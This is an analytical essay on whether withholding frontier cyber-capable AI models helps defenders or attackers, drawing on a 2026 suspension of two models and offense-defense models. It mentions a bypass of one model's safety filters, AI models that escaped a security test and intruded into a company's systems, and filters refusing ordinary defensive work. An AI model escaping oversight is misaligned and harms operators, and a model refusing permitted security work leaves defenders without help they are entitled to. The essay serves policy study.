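The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A real company might have noticed an intruder within 15 hours, though many wouldn't have.

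OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 4 September, eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had held GPT-6 Astra back for another two months, its users would have spent that time with GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got through this network.

Other tests show a much smaller difference between the same two models. The security research firm Irregular tests individual skills as well as complete attacks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded 100% of the time in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores were 100% and 94% in simulated network attacks, and 52% and 51% in avoiding detection.

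These results fit together if a complete attack needs many steps in a row. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time gets through 20 steps in about 12% of attempts. At 99% per step, it gets through in about 82%. The arithmetic is rough because real models can go back and retry, but it shows how a modest improvement in single skills can separate a model that usually fails from one that usually succeeds. Benchmarks of short tasks may therefore understate how far the next-best model lags on long attacks. The same should hold for long defensive jobs, such as tracing a flaw through a large program and fixing it without breaking anything.

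AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. An attacker who couldn't get GPT-6 Astra might have done as well with a Claude model, in which case the real loss would have been smaller. Open-weight models are a less likely substitute. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 multi-stage attacks in Irregular's tests at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, but the leading closed models did better.

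The most important fact for interpreting the result is that the safeguards were switched off. An attacker who signed up for GPT-6 Astra in September got the public version, which refused more than nine in ten of the trick requests in OpenAI's tests. When a developer withholds a model, attackers lose only the help they could have got despite its filters. Depending on how good the filters are, that may be anything from a small part to nearly all of what the model can do in AISI's laboratory.

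### Which models attackers choose

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that attackers are "unlikely to rely heavily on closed models", so restricting these mainly hurts defenders. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic have teams that watch for abuse and block accounts, so an attacker who uses their closed models risks losing the account in the middle of an operation and leaving a record of it. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, nobody monitors them, and an attacker can remove their safety training and train them further for hacking. Saxe wants developers to release closed models widely, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse.

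Some serious attackers have still used closed models. Booz Allen cites the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, the first large one in which AI did almost all the work. The attackers used Claude. Anthropic caught them, so Saxe is right that monitoring makes this risky, but the attackers evidently thought the risk was worth taking. A spy agency may accept losing some accounts if only the best model can do what it wants.

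That campaign took place when open-weight models were six to ten months behind on AISI's tests, and an attacker might choose differently now. Aspen Digital expects attackers to prefer open models to ones that American companies watch closely. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 gives malicious actors significantly more hacking ability, but they base this on laboratory tests rather than a count of attacks.

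Aspen Digital describes three real cases from 2026 without naming the AI model used in any of them, so its account doesn't establish how easily attackers can use another model instead. In May, Google's threat intelligence team identified an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, which it believes AI helped to develop. In July, the security company Sysdig described what it considers the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. That same month, the incident response firm Sygnia was investigating an intrusion in which agents did much of the work.

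Developers' threat reports are also biased toward attackers who use closed models. Anthropic can search the conversations on its own service for signs of an attack, but nobody can search those with an open-weight model that a criminal runs on a rented server. The reports would therefore be full of closed models even if most attackers had moved to open-weight ones. They can prove that attackers use closed models, but not what share of attacks involve them.

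Many attackers probably don't need a strong model. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, finds that criminals use AI for phishing messages, copies of websites and some attack steps, but sees little sign that they commonly use it to discover new flaws. They still make plenty of money from old, unpatched flaws, and they avoid extra work. Saxe similarly reads the threat reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft as showing that AI has mostly improved existing methods. A gang that needs a convincing email in good French wouldn't have to switch models if the strongest coding model were withheld, because the one it already uses is good enough.

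This suggests that the attackers who lose most are a few capable groups with difficult targets, who are also the most likely to do great damage. Saxe objects that skilled, well-funded teams can already break into any organisation they want with traditional methods. But these teams have a limited number of skilled people, and a model that can take over a hardened network for $168 would let them attack many more organisations at once.

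### What changed after GLM-5.3

We can estimate what attackers lost while Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview by looking at what they did once they had a similar model. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) considers GLM-5.3 the first open-weight model to reach Mythos Preview's level. More than a month after anyone could download it, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He inferred that if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April, there would have been more incidents but no disaster, and the world would have been "more or less fine".

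A wave of critical flaws in widely used software, including PHP, followed in what people called "Black October". Lambert still largely holds his view, but writes that he is nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" is the right word.

A month is a short time for such a test, because attackers have to build exploits and use them, and victims have to notice and report the damage. Also, by the time GLM-5.3 appeared, keystone defenders had spent months fixing flaws that Mythos Preview had found. If Mythos Preview had been released with open weights in April, attackers could have used it on software without those fixes, so a quiet September is weak evidence of how April would have gone. October is hard to interpret too, because many of the new disclosures came from defenders, and a large number of disclosed flaws is partly a sign that defenders are finding them before attackers do.

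### Defenders can switch too

In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered an intruder in its systems. The intruder turned out to be OpenAI's models, which had escaped from a security test. According to Aspen Digital, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' filters blocked the work because it looked too much like hacking. The company switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so no sensitive data had to leave the company. It made the switch during the emergency, without a long approval process.

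Defenders now also have plausible substitute models for ordinary programming. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's business grow, whereas hardly anyone did valuable work with the best-known open model of early 2025. In Wu and colleagues' secure coding tests, GLM-5.3 scored less than four percentage points below Fable 5. The cyber lags of four to seven months are a weaker guide to this kind of work, because nearly all the benchmarks behind Epoch AI's index measure attack skills and only one is explicitly about defence.

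Easy switching between models reduces what both attackers and defenders lose when one is withheld. If GLM-5.3 were as good as the withheld model at everything, and anyone could adopt it in a day, neither attackers nor defenders would lose anything. Someone who says that attackers will just use another model, and that defenders will suffer badly, has to explain why defenders can't use that model too.

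Unlike Hugging Face, a hospital with two security staff doesn't employ people who run large AI models for a living. Many organisations also won't use Chinese models on their code. Aspen Digital mentions worries about espionage and tampering, and reports that in July the US government was considering a ban on Chinese open models. Saxe has the same concern about Chinese-controlled models running commands on important servers, so he wants American developers to release stronger open-weight models. A US agency that can't use GLM-5.3 might have to use a much weaker model than the criminals attacking it.

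Defenders can remove some of these obstacles in advance. Aspen Digital writes that organisations now have to plan for losing access to a leading model because of a government order or a supplier's restrictions. A bank that has approved a second supplier and tested its scanning harness on that supplier's model could switch in days. A bank that starts looking only after losing access to its model might need the 11 weeks or more that most large AI purchases take.

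## The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic turned off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all its customers, including the trusted defenders. Everyone using either model had to switch to another with no time to prepare. Developers worked with Fable 5 for three days, without it for 19, and then with it again, so researchers could compare what defenders said they had lost with what changed in practice.

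### From the order to the restoration

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strict filters. It released the same model with fewer filters, called Mythos 5, to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called government officials on 11 June about a way around the safeguards, and that at least five other companies had called by the morning of 12 June. The Commerce Department restricted both models that day because it feared that foreign military intelligence services could use the models' hacking abilities.

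The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. It required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. By about 10 pm, users had lost access to Fable 5.

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let approved organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The approved list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026)). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for other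 Glasswing partners, including those abroad, so some defenders waited longer than 19 days.

### The government's case

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models (Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave a fuller account, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a trusted partner had found a way past the filters that separate Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then issued the order reluctantly and wanted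 to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the bypass.

There is a reasonable argument for acting quickly. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, so the case for selling Fable 5 to the public depended on its filters. When somebody gets past such filters two days after release, officials can't know by the following afternoon how much further the method might go, and attackers may find out while they wait. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis. It also calls a worldwide licence requirement for every foreign person unprecedented.

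The two sides disagree about Friday's events. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. A group linked to China was also reportedly suspected of gaining access to Mythos, but Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised this in their talks about the bypass.

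Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reports that he said such assessments came from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and that the order had not gone through an interagency review because it didn't need one.

Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. These results make the demonstration look harmless, but they cover only the flaws in Amazon's report and can't rule out that the bypass would have worked on something harder, which was the government's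 worry.

### What defenders said they lost

Two days after the shutdown, more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the effort, and signatories came from Google, Adobe, Zoom and other companies. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" and that no real risk justified it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

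The same letter described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Zack Korman, cofounder of an AI security startup, told SC Media that the letter's statements contradict each other. The statements are consistent if the models were somewhat better than the alternatives, but then defenders lost only that advantage. Korman also pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos before the suspension.

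Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that the halt cut short companies' experiments with Mythos when defenders had only limited time to prepare before attackers made full use of similar models. Companies with access had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities, test defensive procedures and learn what such models could do.

How much testing stopped depends on whether those companies could still use Mythos Preview, which Glasswing partners had been able to use since April. They probably could, because Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order would not affect access to any of its other models. A partner with both models would then have lost only the improvement from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, after at most three days with the newer model.

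Gloster also warned that rules based on nationality would cause trouble even if a company could enforce them. A security team with two foreign engineers would have to bar them from the model their colleagues used, which could slow the team's patching.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, objected to the reason for the order. Anthropic had shown her the research report behind the order. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had the models repair code with known or deliberately planted flaws, then turned the output by hand, in several steps, into scripts that test the repairs. She argues that defenders find, fix and test flaws this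 way every day, and that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making the model worse at defence.

A maintainer of the photograph service asks a model to add the missing check on caption length and write a test to confirm that the repair works. The natural test is a photograph with a 5,000-character caption, which the repaired program should refuse. The maintainer needs this file, but anyone who sends it to an unpatched server can crash it, though taking over the server would require much more work. Moussouris is therefore right that the request was ordinary defensive work, and the other side is right that the result could help an attacker.

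Moussouris's prediction about the remedy was largely correct. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so part of the defenders' loss continued after 1 July. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that organisations that will never qualify for Mythos are left with Opus 4.8 for this work.

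Even before the shutdown, many public users had been getting Opus 4.8 for security work. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that one researcher's request to "write secure code" triggered a switch from Fable 5 to the older model. A researcher at IBM found that Fable 5 wouldn't read a blog post on a security topic. For requests like these, the shutdown changed almost nothing. The newsletter also describes a test by the security company Endor Labs in which Fable 5 fixed vulnerabilities securely in 19.0% of 200 tasks, which put it in the middle of the company's ranking.

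### Effects on developers' work

The best measurement of the shutdown's effects comes from Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Hua measured the share of their GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that were merged, or accepted into the project, within seven days.

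| | Before release | First three days | Suspension | After return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests naming Fable 5 | – | 82.3% | 0.9% | 26.9% |
| Merged within seven days | 92.7% | 94.6% | 91.8% | 90.5% |
| Pull requests per developer per day | 4.8 | – | 5.0 | 5.2 |

*Fable 5 users in Hua's study. The first row covers pull requests that credit Claude, and the other two cover all of the developers' pull requests.*

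To remove changes that affected everyone, such as a holiday, Hua subtracted the change among the Opus 4.8 users. Access to Fable 5 then raised the share of merged pull requests by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could be zero. As a check, Hua compared the suspension with the weeks before Fable 5 came out, when nobody had the model either, and found a difference of 2.6 points. The method can therefore produce a gap larger than the estimated effect even when access does not change.

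Most of these developers moved to the next Claude model down. During the suspension, 74.6% of their Claude pull requests named Opus 4.8. Claude was credited in 6.7% of all their pull requests, the same share as before Fable 5's release, so there is no sign that they left for a rival.

After Fable 5 returned, 26.9% of their Claude pull requests named it. Its share was about 41% among those that named a model. More than a quarter of the July pull requests credited Claude without naming a model because of one developer's custom settings. Anthropic also limited how much subscribers could use Fable 5 until 7 July. Those limits and the recent release of Sonnet 5 may have lowered Fable 5's share. The figures still suggest that many developers found Opus 4.8 good enough for much of their work.

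Hua's results are much weaker evidence about security. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% had been merged by the programmers who opened them, so a merge mostly means that the programmer was satisfied. The programmer who forgot the caption check would have merged that change too. More than 90% of pull requests were merged, which left little room for a better model to raise the rate. Hua also found that developers undid 0.30% of changes within 30 days for both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, but a hidden vulnerability can easily go unnoticed for longer than that.

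### Scans, patches and attacks

Nobody appears to have published a count of the scans the shutdown stopped, the patches it delayed, or the attacks it caused or prevented. The closest available figure is Anthropic's running total of patched open-source flaws, which grew steadily by a little over 20 a week from May to November. At that pace, a complete stop for 19 days would have meant about 60 fewer patches.

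The totals show no obvious dip, but they are too far apart in time to reveal a short one. A dip would also be unlikely, because maintainers had a backlog to work through even if no new findings arrived. The totals also leave out companies such as Cloudflare, which scan and fix their own code and don't publish weekly figures.

There is even less evidence about how the suspension affected attackers. Moussouris writes that it inconvenienced China but didn't slow it down, because attackers carried on with GPT-5.5 and other capable models. That is plausible, since rival models were available, but she gives no figures. The government hasn't published evidence that the order stopped an attack. Fable 5's filters would also have blocked many attackers before 12 June.

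### How far the result applies to other delays

The timing made a large measurable effect unlikely. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few large organisations could have approved it yet. If the shutdown delayed their reviews, the effect would have appeared only months later, after Hua's observations ended in mid-July. Damage from a late patch could take just as long to appear. If a scan found a flaw 19 days late and criminals exploited it in October, hardly anyone would trace the attack to the June shutdown.

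Older models also stayed available throughout. The episode therefore tests what people lose when they fall back from Fable 5 to a model like Opus 4.8, which had come out only two weeks earlier. It can't show what would happen if every leading developer withheld its new models for a year and defenders had to rely on much weaker ones.

An unexpected cut-off also causes problems that an announced delay doesn't. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, told affected companies to look for every internal tool that might still call the suspended models. They also had to consider whether customer commitments or data rules required a new review before they moved the work to another model. If Anthropic had waited until 1 July to release Fable 5, companies would have had no tools built on it to reroute. But a team that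 lost the model in June could postpone a difficult job until July, which is harder when a delay lasts for months.

The shutdown may also have changed which models defenders are willing to depend on. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) observes that the order established that a government can withdraw a hosted model at any time without notice. A research manager at the security company Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders around the world had become wary of relying on such models (ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*). According to Resilient Cyber, the security engineer Niels Provos recommends using open-weight models for everyday operations and keeping the leading hosted ones for offline evaluation and simulated attacks. Defenders who follow this advice give up some ability even when the strongest model is available, but they lose less the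 next time someone switches it off.

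## Weighing the two losses in one calculation

Nobody counted the attacks that the June suspension prevented or the patches that it delayed, so the record can't settle whether it did more harm than good. A calculation can't supply the missing counts, but it can show which of them would decide the answer. For defenders and attackers alike:

loss = marginal gain per month at full use × months of full use lost

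Defenders' gain from the model is the harm it helps them prevent, and attackers' gain is the harm it helps them cause. Delaying the model changes total harm by the defenders' loss minus the attackers' loss, so the delay makes people safer only if attackers lose more than defenders do.

### A two-month delay in invented figures

Suppose a developer could release a model without filters to everyone in January but withholds it from everyone until March. Substitutes match it in month six. The figures are invented, and one unit could stand for $10 million of damage.

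- Keystone defenders would together prevent 6 units a month. They adopt the model at once, so they lose two full months, or 12 units.
- Ordinary firms would also prevent 6 units a month at full use, but they take a year to get there. They lose 0.83 months of full use, or 5 units.
- Attackers would cause 8 extra units a month. They also adopt at once, so they lose 16 units.

Defenders lose 17 units and attackers lose 16, so the delay adds 1 unit of harm. Each row of the table below changes one thing about this example.

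| What changes | Defenders lose | Attackers lose | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 16 | +1 |
| Patching capacity halves the keystone defenders' gain | 11 | 16 | −5 |
| Attackers can get half their gain from other models | 17 | 8 | +9 |
| Attackers and defenders can both get half their gain from other models | 8.5 | 8 | +0.5 |
| The developer's own scans make up a third of the keystone loss | 13 | 16 | −3 |
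| Ordinary firms do all their approval work during the delay | 13 | 16 | −3 |
| Substitutes catch up in month 3 | 14 | 16 | −2 |
| Substitutes catch up in month 12 | 23 | 16 | +7 |

*Invented figures. A minus sign means that the delay reduces harm.*

Limited patching capacity reverses the sign of the result, because defenders can't lose fixes they would never have made. Halving the gain probably understates it for a company like Mozilla, which moved more people onto patching, and overstates it for volunteers with a backlog of several years.

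Substitutes for attackers push the result the other way, and the claim that attackers switch freely depends on such substitutes existing. But if defenders can use the same substitutes, both losses halve and the sign of the result stays the same, so the decision only becomes less important.

The developer's scans need to recover only slightly more than 1 of the 17 units to reverse the sign of the result. But the scans recover little if maintainers are already at their limit, so the benefits in those two rows can't simply be added together.

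With these figures, a two-month delay is the worst choice, a four-month delay breaks even, and a full six-month delay reduces harm by 3 units. With each extra month, attackers lose 8 units and keystone defenders lose 6, but ordinary firms lose less and less, because the use they lose comes from earlier in their adoption. This result depends on attackers having no good substitute until month six. If open-weight models close the gap gradually, attackers also lose less in the later months of a delay, which weakens the case for a long one.

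### When both sides look for the same flaws

The formula adds the two losses as if they were independent, but attackers and defenders often search the same code. If the maintainers of the photograph service fix the caption overflow in March, an attacker who discovers it in April gains nothing.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model this race. A program has N flaws. With a certain amount of effort, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, which are called zero-days, and expects to have this many:

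zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

Take a program with 100 flaws. If each side finds 20, the defender has missed 80% of the flaws, so the attacker expects 16 of its 20 to be usable zero-days. If a new model lets each side find 40, the attacker expects 40 × 0.6 = 24, so releasing the model to everyone makes things worse. But if each side could already find 60 and the new model lets each find 90, the expected number of zero-days falls from 24 to 9.

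| Flaws each side finds, old model and new | Nobody gets the new model | Everyone gets it | Only defenders get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 40 | 16 | 24 | 12 |
| 60 and 90 | 24 | 9 | 6 |

*Expected zero-days in a program with 100 flaws.*

Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. When both sides search equally hard, more searching helps attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and helps defenders after that. So whether withholding a model from everyone helps depends on what share of the flaws people can already find, which nobody knows for most software. Giving the model only to defenders produces the best result in both rows.

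The model has three simplifying assumptions. The first is that the two sides find flaws independently, so one side finding a flaw doesn't change the chance that the other has found it. The second is that nobody adds new flaws during the search. The third is that doubling the effort doubles the number of flaws found, until none are left.

The model is probably too pessimistic about AI because it assumes that discoveries are unrelated. Two people running the same AI model on the same code are likely to find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favours the defender. Several teams found the PHP flaws in separate audits, which suggests that this overlap occurs. Older evidence suggests less overlap. In support of the view that attackers seldom hold the flaws that defenders find, Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a 2017 RAND study of zero-days, which they call inconclusive.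 However, that study covers people searching by hand.

The assumption about new flaws makes the model too optimistic, since programmers keep writing vulnerable code. The model also counts a flaw as harmless once a defender has found it, even if the maintainers take ten weeks to fix it. It covers only a single round of searching, so it can't directly represent a head start.

Murphy and Stone's more basic objection is that the result assumes defenders invest in searching for flaws. A hospital that built its own booking system and never scans it has D = 0. Every flaw an attacker finds there is usable, so a coding model that doubles the attacker's discoveries doubles the zero-days. However much coding models improve, the hospital never reaches the part of the curve where defenders benefit. For software like this, the mathematical model implies that the tool should be kept from attackers for as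 long as possible, unless somebody else scans the software for the hospital.

### Whether the flaws run out

Garfinkel and Dafoe's hopeful case also requires a limited supply of flaws. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, describe discovery differently. In their model, a searcher finds flaws at this rate:

R = C × t^(−α)

Here t is the number of weeks spent searching, C is roughly the number of flaws found per week at the start, and α sets how quickly that rate falls. If α is above 1, the total number of flaws found approaches a ceiling, but if α is below 1, it keeps growing indefinitely at a slowing rate.

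Lohn and Jackson estimated these values from earlier studies. Simple fuzz testing has a C of about 85 and an α of around 3, while a crowd of human researchers working for rewards has a C of about 6 and an α of about 0.4. By the formula, the fuzzer finds about 43 flaws in total, nearly all of them in the first months. The humans find close to 100 in their first year and over 400 in ten years.

Lohn and Jackson conclude that faster tools are good for defence, because a software company can find and fix all the flaws the tool can detect before shipping the product. They worry about more creative tools, which keep finding flaws long after people have installed the software.

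The models of 2026 look more like creative tools. Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures on Firefox, a browser that strong models had already searched for months. If few flaws had been left, a better model should have found less. This is one engineer's account of one product, but it gives little support to the idea that defenders are about to find every flaw.

Lohn and Jackson's result doesn't show that defenders would be better off without such a tool, because the flaws are in the software whether or not anyone looks for them. A creative search does harm when attackers do it, or when a public fix reveals a flaw to attackers before users have installed the fix. The result is therefore a reason to keep the tool from attackers and to speed up the installation of fixes, but not much of a reason to keep the tool from Mozilla.

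### The race to install the patch

Once a flaw is public, a computer is in danger if it has no patch yet and somebody has written an exploit. Lohn and Jackson multiply the probabilities of these two conditions, using historical data for each step:

- Developers have a patch ready for 78% of flaws on the day of disclosure. The calculation covers the other 22%, most of which get a patch within two months.
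- Half of the affected computers install a patch within about 100 days.
- About half of the flaws have an exploit within 50 days.

The share of computers that attackers could exploit rises to 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. The model assumes that the steps are independent and that exploits spread instantly once they exist. Its data come from before 2022, so people wrote nearly all of the exploits and patches they cover.

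A model that writes code well could speed up several of these steps, but by different amounts. In a policy brief, Lohn and Jackson estimate that removing all delay in writing patches would lower the peak by only about 13%, while installing patches five times faster would lower it by about 25%. Instant exploits would leave 60% more computers exposed on day 100. If AI made both exploits and patches instantly, 30% more computers would still be exposed than before, because somebody would still have to install the patches.

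For flaws that become public without a patch, this suggests that a model's monthly gain may well be larger for attackers than for defenders, as in the invented example. In Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the remedy also depends on how soon companies install patches. If AI can write more reliable patches and test them on a copy of a company's systems, companies can install them sooner and defenders get the advantage. Otherwise attackers still have time to exploit a flaw before companies install the patch. A hospital that adopts the model a year late will also be slow to get this benefit, unless its suppliers do the testing.

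However, the calculation starts at disclosure. It leaves out cases where defenders use a strong model to find a flaw and prepare the patch before any attacker knows about it, and this may be the model's main benefit to them.

### What early access did for the first partners

Mosk (2026) measured that benefit in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* by comparing the large US companies that got Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the excluded companies, the partners more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact ones. They took no longer than before to fix flaws that people reported to them.

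So these companies did not lack patching capacity the way open-source maintainers did, which makes the row in the invented example that halves the keystone defenders' gain look less plausible for them.

The effect on attacks is harder to interpret. Before the programme, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. That share fell by about two thirds, mostly because fewer flaws were already under attack when the companies disclosed them. But the number of exploited vulnerabilities didn't change. If a company discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit as many as before, the share halves even though nobody has prevented an attack.

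Mosk reads the pattern as a sign that the partners found flaws before attackers did. The additional disclosures evidently didn't give attackers more to use, which is good news, but the pattern is weaker evidence that the partners stopped attacks in those months. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* says attackers have ever exploited only 5–6% of discovered vulnerabilities, so most of the extra fixes were unlikely to prevent attacks soon.

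The benefit may come later, when attackers get models that can find the flaws the partners have already fixed. The keystone defenders' gain from fixes made during a head start would then be small at first and large from month six, instead of a steady 6 units a month. An estimate that stops counting in month six would miss most of that gain.

Mosk's comparison also has limits. Chinese companies work under different disclosure rules, and the study can't show whether users installed the patches. The companies also had AI models of their own, so the study measures the advantage of Mythos Preview over weaker tools, which is close to the input the formula requires.

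### What the formula leaves out

Averages can hide rare disasters that would change the result. Suppose that in each month with the model, attackers have a 1-in-1,000 chance of carrying out an attack that causes 2,000 units of harm, perhaps by shutting down a country's power grid. This adds 2 units a month to attackers' expected gain. They then lose 20 units over the two-month delay instead of 16, so the delay reduces expected harm by 3 units instead of adding 1.

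In about 998 of every 1,000 such delays, though, there would have been no disaster either way, and anyone looking back would conclude that the delay had done slight harm. Past attacks are therefore little evidence about this input, and people may never be able to settle disagreements about it with data. The input also belongs on the defenders' side, because a keystone defender with the model might have fixed the flaw that made the disaster possible.

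The formula also leaves out everything except security. Delaying a general-purpose model postpones its help with ordinary software, science and letters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for a slower pace of AI development, but lists medicine, science and poverty reduction among AI's benefits and gives them as one reason not to stop. A delay that prevents 3 units of cyber harm does more harm than good if users lose 10 units' worth of other work. A delay also costs the developer revenue. This may make the developer too eager to release the model, and may make a rival's warnings about the release less trustworthy.

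The formula also does not show who suffers the harm. Two delays could cause the same total harm, but one might hurt large banks, which can absorb a loss, while the other hurts small hospitals, which may have to turn patients away.

### How much each form of access recovers

Developers usually choose something between the two options the example has compared so far, withholding the model from everyone and releasing it to everyone without filters. Suppose in the same two months the developer either gives the model only to keystone defenders or releases it to the public with filters that block 80% of the attackers' gain and 20% of the defenders'. In each case, everyone gets the full model after two months.

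| Form of access during the two months | Share of defenders' 17 units recovered | Attackers lose | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld from everyone | 0% | 16 | +1 |
| Staged access for keystone defenders | 71% | 16 | −11 |
| Filtered release to everyone | 85% | 12.8 | −10.2 |
| Staged access plus filtered release | 99% | 12.8 | −12.6 |

*Invented figures, compared with an unrestricted release.*

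Staged access recovers the 12 units that keystone defenders would have lost, but the other 5 are still lost. A filtered release recovers more, because ordinary firms can start their approval work on release day. They lose a fifth of the little use they would have made of the model in those months, or 0.2 units. Keystone defenders lose a fifth of their 12 units, or 2.4.

Staged access depends on keeping the model among approved users. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. With these figures, though, staged access would be worse than withholding the model from everyone only if a leak gave attackers more than three quarters of their gain.

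The defenders outside the programme are a bigger problem. OpenAI recently limited GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, to vetted defenders, with Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the first users. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O’Shei (2026) welcomes the head start but points out that these companies rely on open-source projects that lack corporate defence budgets. The maintainers of those projects receive the findings but don't have the model themselves.

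Some of the benefit reaches outsiders. Mosk found that independent researchers who had searched only the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were probably looking for code where the new model hadn't already found every flaw worth a reward. Companies outside the programme thus got more attention from human experts, which may make up for a small part of what they lost.

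The outcome of a filtered release depends on how well the filters work, and the 80% is only a guess. GPT-6 Astra refused most of the trick requests in OpenAI's tests, but an attacker can try again after a refusal, so the share of requests a filter blocks may be much higher than the share of harm it prevents. Somebody found a way past Fable 5's filters within two days of its release. Real filters also stay in place after the first two months, so the losses they cause continue on both sides.

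Adding a filtered public release to staged access gives ordinary firms 4.8 units, but it also gives attackers any gain the filters fail to block. In this example, the public release is worth it only if the filters block at least 70% of the attackers' gain. A developer that doubts its filters can do that should keep to staged access for now.

### The inputs behind three positions

The R Street Institute, a free-market US think tank, argued in June for wide access. It assumes, partly on the basis of AISLE's tests of small open-weight models, that attackers already have models about as good as the restricted ones. Those tests are weak evidence. If the assumption is true, withholding a model takes almost nothing from attackers, and the 17 units that defenders lose are wasted. Saxe reaches a similar conclusion but wants developers to monitor users closely.

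R Street also compares scores on CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, about 25% higher than the public Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 66.6%. On ExploitBench, according to Mosk, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, about 41% higher than GPT-5.5, which scored 40.7. ExploitBench tests how well models build exploits, a skill attackers need more than defenders do. If public models were nearly as good, defenders, like attackers, would lose little from the restriction.

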